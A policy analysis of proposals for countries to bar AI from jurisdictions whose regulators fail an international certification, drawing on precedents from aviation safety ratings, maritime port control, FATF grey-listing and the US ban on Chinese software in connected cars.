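# How a country could keep out AI from states whose regulators fall short

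## The proposal and the ways AI crosses a border

Jurisdictional certification is a proposal for an international body to check whether each country's AI regulator meets agreed minimum standards. Member countries would refuse AI from any country that failed, including AI from its most careful developers. The fullest version is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), written by a dozen academics and policy researchers, two of them at Microsoft. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)".

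UN agencies for aviation and shipping audit how well governments supervise airlines and ships, and the Financial Action Task Force does much the same for money laundering. Individual states then act on the results, for instance by barring a country's airlines. Trager and colleagues propose copying this arrangement for civilian AI, which covers everything except systems that states build for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. They are mainly concerned with "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety.

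To certify a country, the IAIO would check whether national law includes the standards and whether the regulator can reliably enforce them. The authors don't settle on a set of standards, but they sketch one version. National regulators would license any model whose training takes more than about a trillion trillion (10^24) arithmetic operations, the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed firm. The figures are examples, and the authors expect the threshold for models to change as algorithms improve.

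The proposal leaves the inspection of companies to national regulators, mainly to protect secrets, since international inspectors inside a leading laboratory would learn training methods that rival governments want. The scheme therefore depends on competent national regulators. Small states could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms. For the leading AI states, the 2023 proposal simply assumed that regulators would emerge. The United States had yet to establish one in July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, industry and the administration might soon agree on a body resembling FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

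### Enforcement through trade

The IAIO would have no penalties of its own. Members would supply the force through their trade laws.

Under the import rule, a member country allows the import or sale of an AI product only if every jurisdiction in the product's supply chain is certified. This is market-access denial, in which a country, called the importing state, bars anyone from selling, offering or using AI from a given source within its borders. Suppose a hospital wants scheduling software from a firm in another member country, and the firm built the software on a model from an uncertified country. The hospital cannot get the software, even though the seller's home regulator is in good standing.

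The rule's reach depends on its wording, and Trager and colleagues word it in more than one way. One version would admit only AI products whose supply chains lie entirely within certified jurisdictions. Another would have members require "any AI involved in product development" to have been trained in a certified jurisdiction. Only the second version would exclude an office chair whose designer used an AI tool trained in an uncertified country, because a chair would not normally count as an AI product. But the first would arguably exclude a model that a company trained in a certified country on data that contractors prepared in an uncertified one, which the second would admit. Derived models, which developers make by further training or altering another model, are even harder to classify, because their training may have happened in two countries with different standing.

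Under the export rule, members withhold the inputs of AI development, above all specialised chips, from uncertified countries, and may withhold models and finished products too. A country would need certification to receive these exports, but certification alone would probably not be enough. The proposal cites the existing control regimes for missile, nuclear and chemical technology, where a "no undercut" policy stops a buyer whom one member has refused from shopping around among the others. Uncertified countries could still get around the rule on chips through diversion, in which an exported good reaches a buyer or country that the rules did not allow to receive it, or through remote access, in which the user works over a network with chips that never leave a permitted country.

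In *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, Harack (2024) distinguishes "basic" from "strong" enforcement of these rules. In the basic version, each participating country voluntarily restricts trade according to certification. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before the IAIO can certify it. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack make the import ban one of the certification standards and suggest the export ban as another. They think a few major states could start on these terms, and the trade rules would then give other states a reason to join.

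The case for the strong version is that it addresses the free-rider problem. When a country breaks an ordinary international agreement, a member that punishes it loses trade and goodwill, while all the members benefit. Each would rather leave the punishment to another, and often nobody acts. If every member's law already forbids buying from an uncertified country, a government that wants to keep buying must either repeal its own law, and so lose its certification and its access to the other members' markets, or persuade the others to change the standard. A government then needs collective action to avoid enforcement, which Trager and colleagues say reverses the usual logic "to some extent".

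The qualification is needed because a government can keep the law on the books, underfund the office that applies it, and stay certified for as long as the IAIO fails to notice or is unwilling to act. The pressure also depends on the members' markets being worth more than what lies outside them, though a small number of large markets might be enough. The authors concede that the strong version takes more political will to launch, and that the exit of a key state could set off further exits that reduce the agreement to its basic form or end it. In the scheme's favour, they cite Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects, and they note that parts of maritime regulation already require enforcement provisions in domestic law. They also argue, in an appendix, that world trade law leaves room for such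 bans.

Trager and colleagues write much less about whether states would be able to refuse foreign AI than about whether they would be willing to. They admit that software is harder to control than physical products, and expect that the import rule will "likely require the continued evolution of export control frameworks". Apart from some remarks on tracing digital goods, they do not work out what a customs service or a regulator would do.

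### Five routes to a user

A foreign developer is often beyond the importing state's reach, so the state gives its order to an intermediary, a company it can compel, such as an importer, an app store, a cloud host, a bank or a contractor. The intermediary must then establish provenance, which means where the AI system and the models inside it were made, and the evidence for that. Both steps vary greatly with how the AI enters the country.

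To train a model, a developer runs a very large computation that adjusts many numbers, often billions, until the model performs well. These numbers, called the model weights, fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Trager and colleagues note that such files can be copied exactly and moved over the internet or on consumer storage devices, and that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A copy can therefore run in many places, even though the original may have needed a data centre to train.

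A foreign model may enter the country **inside a physical product**, such as a car, a camera or a medical device. The state can order the importer or the manufacturer to keep it out, and customs officers can hold the goods at the port. This route is the closest to ordinary trade and the easiest to police, but officers cannot tell which models a car contains by looking at it. They rely on the manufacturer's declaration, and the manufacturer relies on its suppliers. A software update can also replace the model after the sale.

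**As an app.** The obvious intermediary is the app store. Apple and Google run the main stores for phones in most countries, so an order needs few recipients. A store can identify the developer account that submitted an app, but not necessarily the model that answers the user, because many apps are mainly an interface to a server elsewhere. Removing the app also leaves the developer's website in place.

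AI can enter a country **as a remote service**. The model stays on the provider's servers, and users send it requests through a website or an API, an interface that lets their own software send the requests. A business can build a whole product on an API without having a copy of the model. The state can order internet providers to block the service, or banks and card companies to stop payments to it. If the AI provider has an office or assets in the country, the state can also order it to impose a region block, which means refusing to serve users it believes are in certain countries or have owners from them.

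*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models while they are in use, treats cross-border use as visible to governments that coordinate but invisible to any one regulator acting alone. The government of the country where the provider is based has the most control. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. An importing state can obstruct access to a foreign service but cannot shut it down.

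**As downloaded weights.** Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines. A state could order the websites that host the files to remove them, and cloud companies to stop offering the model to customers. After the download, the only intermediary left may be the organisation using the model, and a person running it at home has none. No government could have switched off existing copies for 18 days or any other period.

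**As output or a component in someone else's product.** A domestic company may put a foreign model behind its own customer-service software, or use one to write code, translate a manual or design a part. The buyer deals with a familiar local company. Regulators must make that seller or contractor answer for its suppliers, and for their suppliers. Trager and colleagues discuss chain-of-custody auditing, which follows an item through the whole supply chain. They give the example of certified timber. Nobody can tell planks from different forests apart once they are mixed, so auditors must check every firm that handled the wood. They observe that digital goods can be just as hard to tell apart, and that techniques exist for marking them. Marking helps when makers want recognition, but someone hiding the origin of text or code can leave the mark off.

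The proposal partly addresses the problem of provenance. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues note that global supply chains can make AI products "nearly inscrutable" to regulators unless they can rely on each other's standards. Inside the club, then, an importing state might accept the word of the seller's home regulator instead of tracing every model itself. That works only if each certified regulator polices the foreign models its own companies buy in. If one is lax, substandard foreign models could reach every other member through its companies' products.

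A developer can also use several routes at once, such as an app for the public, an API for businesses and model weights that anyone can download for free. Closing one route may only move users to another.

### What to ask of each case

No certification regime for AI exists. In September 2026, a group of leaders asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The call had the support of 21 countries and the European Commission, but not the United States or China (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The American alternative at that point was a voluntary accord between the White House and six large technology companies, with no formal enforcement mechanism (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call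 for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

Certification of AI products is not much further along. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), governments and industry still have to extend to AI the international networks through which countries recognise each other's certificates.

The evidence therefore has to be indirect, drawn from real cases in which a state tried to keep out foreign AI, or something like it, usually for reasons unrelated to certification. The same questions apply to each case.

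1. Who must refuse? An order to two app stores is a different undertaking from an order to every company that buys software.
2. How does that intermediary establish provenance? It may have a supplier's declaration, a company register, a technical test, or nothing better than the brand name.
3. What is the penalty, and does it fall on someone with enough at stake to care?
4. What is the cheapest evasion, and who would use it? Exclusion has two purposes, to keep unsafe AI out and to cost the uncertified country money so that it improves its regulation. A hobbyist running free weights at home defeats the first purpose and barely touches the second. A bank that quietly buys access through a foreign subsidiary defeats both.
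5. Does the rule turn on the quality of a foreign regulator, or on something else, such as ownership?

How much a case can show about certification depends on the answer to the last question. A government that loses market access because of weak regulation can pass a law and hire inspectors, but it can do very little if it is excluded because of which country it is. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among trusted partners and restrict access for adversaries. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises this plan. Such a coalition might use the same customs forms and orders to cloud companies as the IAIO's members would, but an adversary that built an excellent regulator would have no assurance of being admitted.

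## Aviation, shipping and finance: excluding whole countries for weak oversight

Governments already turn away foreign companies because their home regulators are not good enough, most clearly in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which Trager and colleagues took as one of their models, sets minimum standards for how states supervise their airlines. When a country falls short of them, the United States freezes its airlines at their existing level of service, while the European Union can ban them altogether.

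### How the United States rates a country

After a foreign airline's accident in New York in 1990, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, began to check the authorities that supervised foreign airlines flying to the United States. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016) describes a trial that included visits to 12 countries, after which the agency made the programme permanent in August 1992. Two-thirds of the authorities in the first assessments fell short of their obligations under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024).

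An assessment team usually spends about a week in the country. It has a leader, inspectors for flight operations and maintenance, and an aviation lawyer. They work through a checklist of eight "critical elements", which include aviation law, trained staff, licensing, surveillance and the ability to resolve safety problems. A country must meet the standard on all eight to get Category 1; otherwise it gets Category 2, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The FAA can also rate a country without a visit, using other reliable information. Before downgrading a country, it holds final discussions in which the foreign regulator can present its corrections.

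The team does not assess any airline. A careful airline with a poor regulator gets the same rating as its most careless competitor.

Countries enforce these exclusions mostly by withholding permits. Under the Chicago Convention, an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled international flights into it. To fly its own planes to the United States, a foreign airline needs a licence from the Department of Transportation and "operations specifications" from the FAA. If the airline's home country is in Category 2, the two agencies stop granting any new permissions.

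Under the US Department of Transportation's *Clarification Concerning Examination of Foreign Air Carriers’ Request for Expanded Economic Authority* (1995), airlines from a Category 2 country may continue the services they already fly and renew the authority for them. They may add or expand services only with planes leased with crew from an airline that is US-authorised and properly supervised. An airline that does not yet serve the United States cannot start with its own planes.

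The rating also affects code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats on another's flight under its own name and flight number. US airlines may not add their codes to flights by a Category 2 country's airlines, and when Mexico was downgraded, as described below, they had to remove existing codes. The rating does not cover the Category 2 country's airlines when they fly domestically or to third countries.

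The FAA once had a harsher rating, Category 3, which barred a country's airlines from flying their own planes to the United States. It merged that rating into Category 2 in 2000, so it now lets airlines keep flying their planes to the United States even after it finds their country's supervision below the international minimum. The FAA watches these airlines more closely and can immediately stop a particular one over a known danger. But a Category 2 rating is better suited to pressuring a government than to protecting passengers from the airlines already flying.

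Ratings also become outdated. In 2024 the FAA said that its information on a country is unreliable after an assessment unless the two regulators keep working together, and that an old Category 1 rating may give travellers "a false sense of safety". It proposed dropping inactive countries from the list after two years instead of four, and marking a Category 1 rating with an asterisk during a reassessment.

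### Mexico, 2021 to 2023

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021 and downgraded the country on 25 May 2021. Existing flights could continue, but new services and routes could not begin, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021) reports that Delta had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights, although Aeromexico could keep its code on Delta's.

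Volaris, a Mexican low-cost airline, told investors that the decision was not an assessment of Mexican carriers and that its own safety record had not changed. It could no longer add aircraft to its FAA operations specifications, but it could still buy planes and use them in Mexico and Central America.

The freeze still left some room for growth. According to AirInsight (2022), the chief executive of Volaris said in mid-2022 that the airline could still increase the frequency of its US flights and had room for two more aircraft under the FAA's limit. The downgrade limited Volaris's growth in the US market, but the airline expanded in others. Across its whole network, it carried 38% more passengers in the first half of 2022 than a year earlier.

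US airlines faced no such limit and took the business. According to Argus' calculations in *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023), the three main Mexican airlines held about 27% of the market between the two countries in the first half of 2023, down from 32% before the downgrade, a loss of roughly a sixth of their share. This simply compares their share before and after the downgrade, and air travel was recovering from the pandemic over that period, so the downgrade may not account for all of the loss.

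Mexico failed another review in 2022. It overhauled its civil aviation law, and FAA experts visited several times under technical assistance agreements. The FAA restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023, nearly 28 months after the downgrade, and Mexican airlines quickly added US routes, according to AirlineGeeks' *A Synopsis*.

The burden fell on airlines that could not fix the fault themselves. Volaris could lobby for a better regulator but could not hire the inspectors. The government could hire them, and it knew what to fix because the FAA had given it written findings. Even with that help, Mexico, a middle-income country with its largest foreign market at stake, needed more than two years to do it.

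### The European ban

An airline on the EU Air Safety List, which the European Commission first published in 2006, may not fly to, from, within or over the EU. The Commission can list a single airline for its own failings, or every airline certified by a country whose national authority cannot meet its international obligations. According to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List*, a country-wide ban covers even airlines the Commission has never heard of. Officials therefore don't have to track every small operator that opens or changes its name.

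The June 2026 update banned 154 airlines. The Commission's press release, carried in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), attributes 126 of the bans to inadequate oversight by the authorities of 16 countries. Another 22 airlines are Russian, and six are individual airlines from elsewhere. Two more, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, may fly to the EU only with certain types of aircraft. Country-wide bans can have exceptions, as in Angola, where two airlines are exempt.

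The total number of banned airlines was 129 in December 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024), and 169 in June 2025, according to EU Reporter (2025). Most of the change came from whole-country bans. Outside them, the number of banned airlines was 29 in December 2024 and 28 in June 2026. In December 2024, Air Tanzania was the only Tanzanian airline the Commission had banned, but by June 2026 it had banned every airline Tanzania certifies.

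The same update took all Kyrgyz airlines off the list, because the country's safety oversight had improved over 20 years. The Commission says that countries under scrutiny tend to improve to stay off the list. That is plausible, but judging by Kyrgyzstan, the pressure can take a very long time to work on a country with few flights to lose.

The list also warns travellers. In a survey for the Commission in early 2026, only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. They may not act on that intention, however, and only 12% check the list before flying.

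The EU and the United States both apply ICAO's standards, but they do not exclude the same countries. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh in Category 2 in April 2025, but Bangladesh was not among the EU's 16 excluded countries in June 2026. Some of the difference comes from timing and scope, since the FAA rates only countries with a current or proposed air link to the United States. Still, importing states that share a standard can evidently reach different verdicts when each judges for itself. Under the AI proposal, an international body would make the judgment instead.

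### Leased planes and second certificates

The main way around both regimes is the wet lease, a legal arrangement in which an airline hires a plane together with its crew from another airline. A banned airline can still sell tickets for flights to the EU if it wet-leases from an airline that is not banned and the operation meets the safety standards. The plane may carry the banned airline's colours. Under US rules, an airline from a Category 2 country can add services in the same way.

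This exception weakens the ban if the aim is to deprive a country's airlines of revenue, because the banned airline keeps its customers and brand, though it has to pay another operator to fly them. The exception makes sense as a safety measure because the plane and crew belong to an operator whose own regulator is acceptable, so passengers get the supervision that the ban was meant to secure.

An airline group can also obtain a certificate in a second country. The Mexican airline Volaris set up a subsidiary in El Salvador in 2018. The subsidiary received its operating certificate in August 2021, three months after Mexico's downgrade, and began flying the next month. ch-aviation's *Volaris El Salvador plans US debut in late 1Q22* reported that the subsidiary was using an Airbus transferred from its parent. The United States then approved its routes to New York, Los Angeles and Washington,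 according to Aviation Week's *Volaris El Salvador Granted Final Approval For US Routes*.

Volaris had planned the subsidiary long before the downgrade, as part of an expansion in Central America. The new routes started from San Salvador, so they did not replace the Mexican routes it could not open. But the case shows that a group can move aircraft from a downgraded country's register to one in good standing without breaking any rule. Whether that defeats the purpose of the downgrade depends on whether the second regulator actually supervises the operation.

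Small operators face fewer restrictions. During Mexico's downgrade, foreign charter companies could still request up to 12 US flights a year without the usual certificate, according to NBAA (2021), the American business aviation association.

Re-registration can also leave an airline worse off. In 2022, after sanctions led foreign leasing companies to demand their planes back, Russia moved hundreds of them onto its own register and let its airlines fly them without valid airworthiness certificates. The Commission responded by adding 21 Russian airlines to the list. Re-registration had not made the planes harder to identify, because their makers, owners and previous registers all had records of them.

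### Why it is easy to refuse a plane

An airliner needs a runway, and a country has a limited number of international airports. Air traffic controllers know about each flight before it arrives. If a plane did land without permission, its crew would be on the ground with it, and the state could impound an aircraft worth tens of millions of dollars.

An official can easily tell which country's regulator is responsible for an airliner, without examining its parts or interviewing an engineer. Every airliner has a registration mark painted on it, and the first characters identify the state of registration, such as N for the United States or XA for a Mexican airline. The operator also holds a certificate from a particular government, and the European Commission's list gives each named airline's certificate number, where known, beside the state responsible for it. A wet-leased plane in a banned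 airline's colours may mislead passengers, but an official can still identify its state of registration from the mark.

Shipping and banking lack some of these advantages, and their rules have had to make up for it.

### Ships that choose their regulator

A merchant ship is as visible as a plane, and it also has a state responsible for it. The state whose flag it flies must inspect it and certify it as safe. But a shipowner can usually choose the flag. Countries such as Panama and Liberia run open registers, often called flags of convenience, which accept ships whose owners have little other connection with the country. Some open registers are strict, but others compete for ships by making few checks, and an owner who dislikes one regulator can move the ship to another without changing its crew or route.

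Ports responded by inspecting foreign ships themselves, under a system known as port state control. Officials board the ships and detain those with serious defects until the owner repairs them. European countries and Canada pool their results through an agreement called the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which has ranked flags on white, grey and black lists according to how often their ships are detained. The ranking is therefore based on the condition of the ships, not on an audit of the regulator's laws and staff.

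The EU's 2009 directive on port inspections bars ships based on both their flag and their own detention record. A ship with a black-listed flag loses access once ports have detained it more than twice in 36 months. For a grey-listed flag, the period is 24 months. Ships under poor flags also get more frequent inspections, which take up the owner's time. These penalties are weaker than the EU's country-wide airline bans, but they work on a fleet that can change its nominal regulator at will, because inspectors check the ship as well as the flag.

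False flags are a cruder evasion. A ship claims to be on a register that never accepted it, or carries papers from a fraudulent registry that the supposed flag state never authorised. Tankers carrying sanctioned oil have used both methods. Port authorities can detect this by asking the government concerned and by checking the ship's International Maritime Organization number, which stays with the hull when the name and flag change. Such ships therefore tend to avoid strict ports and may transfer their cargo at sea to another vessel, which delivers it to the buyer's port under its own papers.

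### The grey list

In finance, where there is no object to inspect, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists countries if it finds serious weaknesses in their controls. A country that agrees to a plan to correct them goes on what people call the grey list. The most serious cases go on a separate black list, and FATF can call for countermeasures against those countries.

The FATF does not tell anyone to stop dealing with a grey-listed country. Banks and investors decide whether the business is worth the extra checks, though some governments leave them less choice. EU law, for example, requires closer scrutiny of dealings with countries on the European Commission's high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's. A bank can usually tell which country a payment's sending bank is in, because the standard bank code includes the country. It has more trouble finding out who ultimately owns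 the money, and a customer can route funds through a company in an unlisted country.

Even this loose arrangement appears expensive for listed countries. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. To separate the effect of listing from that of a country's other troubles, they used machine learning to choose the relevant control variables from a large set of candidates.

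The method can adjust only for factors recorded in the data. The FATF does not choose countries at random, and a government that is losing control of its banks may also be driving investors away for other reasons. The true effect could be much smaller than 7.6% and still be large enough to concern a finance minister. The FATF gets this result without closing a border because it can rely on banks, which already have to identify their customers and face heavy fines for getting it wrong.

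## Import rules: the US ban on Chinese and Russian software in connected cars

The US ban on Chinese and Russian software in new cars is the closest working example of an import ban on goods because of the software inside them. A car carries no mark showing where its software comes from, and companies in several countries may have written it. The United States therefore requires the companies that import or build the cars to find out who wrote the code and sign a statement about it.

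### The legal power and what it covers

The ban rests on Executive Order 13873 of 2019 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025) explains. The act lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The order gives the Commerce Department this power over information and communications technology from companies tied to a "foreign adversary", if the technology poses an unacceptable risk. Officials might use the same order against AI models from China, but not against those from a friendly country with a weak regulator. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to restrict those.

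The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the connected-vehicle rule in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has kept it. The rule is meant to stop an adversary from receiving data from cars or controlling them remotely.

The rule covers two systems in a car, according to *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. The connectivity system exchanges radio signals with the outside world, for instance over a mobile network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The automated driving system can perform the entire task of driving for a sustained period, even if only on certain roads. The rule bans Chinese and Russian software in both systems, but hardware only in the connectivity system. A system that steers while a human supervises does not perform the entire task, so it could use a Chinese AI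 model without breaking the rule.

The rule also exempts firmware, the code that directly controls one hardware device. It exempts code from before 17 March 2026 too, provided that no company tied to an adversary has altered it since. But BIS still applies the rule to old code that a foreign company supplies after that date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*.

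Open-source software is exempt too, unless a company has modified it and kept the changes to itself. The exemption covers only software whose full human-readable source code is available to users. Model weights are not source code, so it is unclear whether a Chinese open-weight model would qualify.

The software ban starts with cars of model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. For hardware without a model year, the ban starts on 1 January 2029. The rule excludes vehicles rated above 10,000 pounds, which include most heavy trucks and buses. According to JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech*, BIS said it would propose a separate rule for commercial vehicles, but the text in force in July 2026 still had the weight limit.

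### Who counts as Chinese

The ban applies to software from any person or company that China or Russia owns, controls, directs or has jurisdiction over, whether they wrote the software or only supplied it. This covers any company with its headquarters or legal seat in either country, even the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker. It also covers a company elsewhere if a Chinese owner can decide important matters, whether through a majority or dominant minority of the shares, board seats or a contract, even if the owner has never used that power. A company is not covered just because it employs Chinese citizens.

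A carmaker under Chinese control faces a stricter ban. It may not sell cars that contain the covered software or hardware, no matter who made it.

These tests reach well into Western supply chains. Ford's American engineers develop the software for the Lincoln Nautilus, but a factory in China installs it, and Ford says it needs government permission to keep importing the car. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters report, also describes how Pirelli, an Italian tyre maker with a large Chinese shareholder, warned that one of its products might fall under the ban. The Italian government then limited how many directors the shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli announced it would make the product in the United States.

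Italy's response is some evidence that a large market can get a foreign government to act. But Italy changed who could control a company without changing the safety of the product.

Before BIS finished the rule, an association of parts suppliers pointed out that global teams write car software together and asked whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code". The final rule sets no minimum amount of code for the restrictions to apply.

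### What the importer signs

The rule applies to American companies and American subsidiaries of foreign ones. A company that imports finished cars, assembles them in the United States or adds automated driving software to them must send the Bureau of Industry and Security a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. Importers of connectivity hardware must do the same. If nothing material has changed by the next year, the company can confirm its earlier declaration instead of filing a new one.

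The software declaration identifies the cars by make, model, trim and series of identification numbers. In it the company certifies that:

- no person tied to China or Russia designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the covered software
- it has investigated its supply chain
- it, or someone it has appointed, holds documents that support the first claim
- it has taken "all possible measures" to ensure that its suppliers will hand over their records if BIS asks.

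The documents must be detailed enough to identify the author, date, component and supplier of every proprietary addition to the software. Many companies would use a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program and where they came from, but they can use other records. Companies keep their records of each transaction for ten years and send them to BIS only on request. A supplier with trade secrets to protect can send its part of the documents directly to BIS, without showing the carmaker.

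An authorised officer or employee signs, and knowingly making a false statement is a crime. But the signer vouches only for what is true to the company's "best knowledge", and the ban itself applies only to those who import or sell "knowingly". The rule defines knowledge broadly, to include being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts.

### One car with a Chinese module

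Suppose a South Korean carmaker exports a car that can drive itself on motorways. The carmaker bought the driving software from a German supplier, which had bought one module from a firm in Shenzhen. The module predicts where nearby vehicles will move, and the Shenzhen firm wrote it in the summer of 2026.

The ban applies because the car can perform the whole driving task on some roads, the module's code is recent and proprietary, and a company in China developed it. The module's size makes no difference. The ban would not apply if the German supplier's own staff had written the module in Munich, even if they were all Chinese citizens.

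BIS deals directly with the carmaker's American subsidiary, which imports the cars, and not with the carmaker's headquarters in Seoul or the German supplier. Before signing, the subsidiary must ask headquarters who wrote the software, headquarters must ask the German supplier, and the supplier must reveal where it bought the module. If everyone answers honestly, the carmaker can replace the module, or the subsidiary can ask BIS for permission to import the cars anyway.

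If the subsidiary knows about the module and signs the declaration anyway, it risks a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation, and an individual risks up to 20 years in prison. But nobody at the port would notice, and BIS does not have to verify the declaration. BIS would probably need a tip from an employee or a competitor. It could then subpoena the records, which would name the Shenzhen firm, be incomplete or be forged.

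A lie further up the supply chain is harder to catch. The German supplier might falsely list itself as the author of the module. The subsidiary would then sign a false declaration in good faith and import the cars. BIS would have difficulty questioning the supplier, which may have no business in the United States. According to BIS guidance, if the subsidiary later learned the truth, it would have 60 days to correct the declaration and 30 days to stop importing and selling the cars. The rule does not require it to recall cars it has already sold.

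A subsidiary would be at greater risk if its records listed no author for the module and it never asked why, because BIS could argue that it had deliberately avoided the facts. BIS would need evidence from inside the company to make that argument, such as an engineer's email asking about the missing author.

Software updates leave another gap. An update alone does not require a new declaration. If the German supplier added the Shenzhen module through an over-the-air update, the subsidiary would have to correct its declaration once it discovered that the stated origin was misleading. But the prohibitions concern the import and sale of new cars, and their wording does not clearly cover a module added after the sale.

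An AI certification scheme could use the same system, and the tracing might be somewhat easier. Thousands of people may contribute to a car's software, whereas a frontier model comes from one developer and a very large training run, which a national regulator would have licensed. The regulator could give each model a number for every supplier to pass on, so an importer would need to collect a few numbers instead of the names of many programmers. The importer would still have to trust its suppliers to name the models they had used.

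### Exemptions, and the case of Polestar

BIS can make exceptions to the ban by issuing authorisations. A general authorisation is open to any company that meets its conditions, unless the company is under Chinese or Russian control. The general authorisations in force in 2026 mostly cover minor uses, such as testing a car on public roads for fewer than 30 days a year, or temporarily importing one for repair or a race. BIS had planned another for small businesses importing fewer than 1,000 units per model year, but dropped the idea and told them to apply individually, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Two General Authorizations and More FAQs*.

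In June 2026, BIS created a more ambitious general authorisation, an Approved Supplier Registry. A supplier applies to have a particular product cleared and explains how it would control any security risk. If BIS approves, carmakers can use the product without seeking permission themselves, though they must still file declarations and watch the list for changes. As with certification, the importer can look up a decision that an official body has already made. The difference is that BIS clears individual suppliers and, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations* notes, can remove one at any time in the interest of national security. In November 2026, BIS was inviting applications on its *General Authorizations* page but had apparently not yet published the list.

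Everyone else needs a specific authorisation. BIS decides applications case by case, normally within 90 days, and may attach conditions to an authorisation. It does not publish its decisions.

Volvo and Polestar, two Swedish car brands under the Chinese group Geely, both needed an authorisation. Volvo received its authorisation in May 2026 after discussions of its governance, technology and data security, according to S&P Global's *Volvo Cars wins US approval to keep selling connected vehicles*. The department refused Polestar in June, although Carscoops reports that the Polestar 3 and Volvo's EX90 share hardware, software and a factory.

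Polestar had offered to let the government audit it and review its cybersecurity. Officials indicated in January that it could stay in the US market, then told it in April that it would lose access, according to AutoGuide's *Polestar Asks Why Volvo Is Exempt*. Jalopnik's *'Contrary To Law' Polestar Still Doesn't Understand Why It's Banned* reports that the company told its dealers in August that it still had no explanation. The loss may be bearable, since the United States accounted for only 6% of Polestar's sales in the first quarter, according to Euronext.

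The department may have had good reasons to treat the two companies differently, but it has not disclosed them, so other companies cannot learn from them and Polestar does not know what it would have to change. Mexico's aviation authority, by contrast, had the FAA's written findings to work from. A certification scheme that aims to improve foreign regulation would also need to give regulators written findings.

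Large carmakers have taken the rule seriously. General Motors told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027, and it will move production of the Buick Envision from China to Kansas in 2028. These changes are costly, though GM may have had other reasons for them, such as tariffs. High tariffs had already kept most Chinese cars out of the United States, so the rule has not yet had to remove a product that many Americans were buying.

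Congress may soon go further. In early December 2026, lawmakers from both parties and both chambers announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, and the House planned to consider it the following week. The House text, as described in EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026), would add Iran and North Korea to the countries covered and, from January 2027, bar vehicles designed or manufactured mainly in those countries. The civil penalty would be the greater of $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction. The restrictions would last 15 years, and the Commerce Department could extend them.

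The sponsors present the bill as both a security measure and protection for American carmakers. In the Select Committee on the CCP's announcement, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), they complain of subsidies and unfair trade practices as well as data collection. Because such a ban would rest partly on trade grounds, China could not end it by regulating its software better.

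### Robots and drones: refusing the radio licence

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, has a simpler way to keep a product out. Most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The FCC cannot authorise anything on its Covered List, which names equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. It can add to the list only after those agencies make a determination.

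The list began in 2021 with named Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. More recently the government has listed whole categories of foreign-made equipment, starting with drones in December 2025 and consumer routers in March 2026. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added power inverters, which convert the current from solar panels and batteries, and "advanced robotic devices", which are mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines. According to Pillsbury, the exclusions include fixed industrial arms and medical robots.

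ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) describes China as the main target, but the ban applies to producers of any nationality. A Japanese robot needs an exemption from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), and so does a robot that an American company builds abroad.

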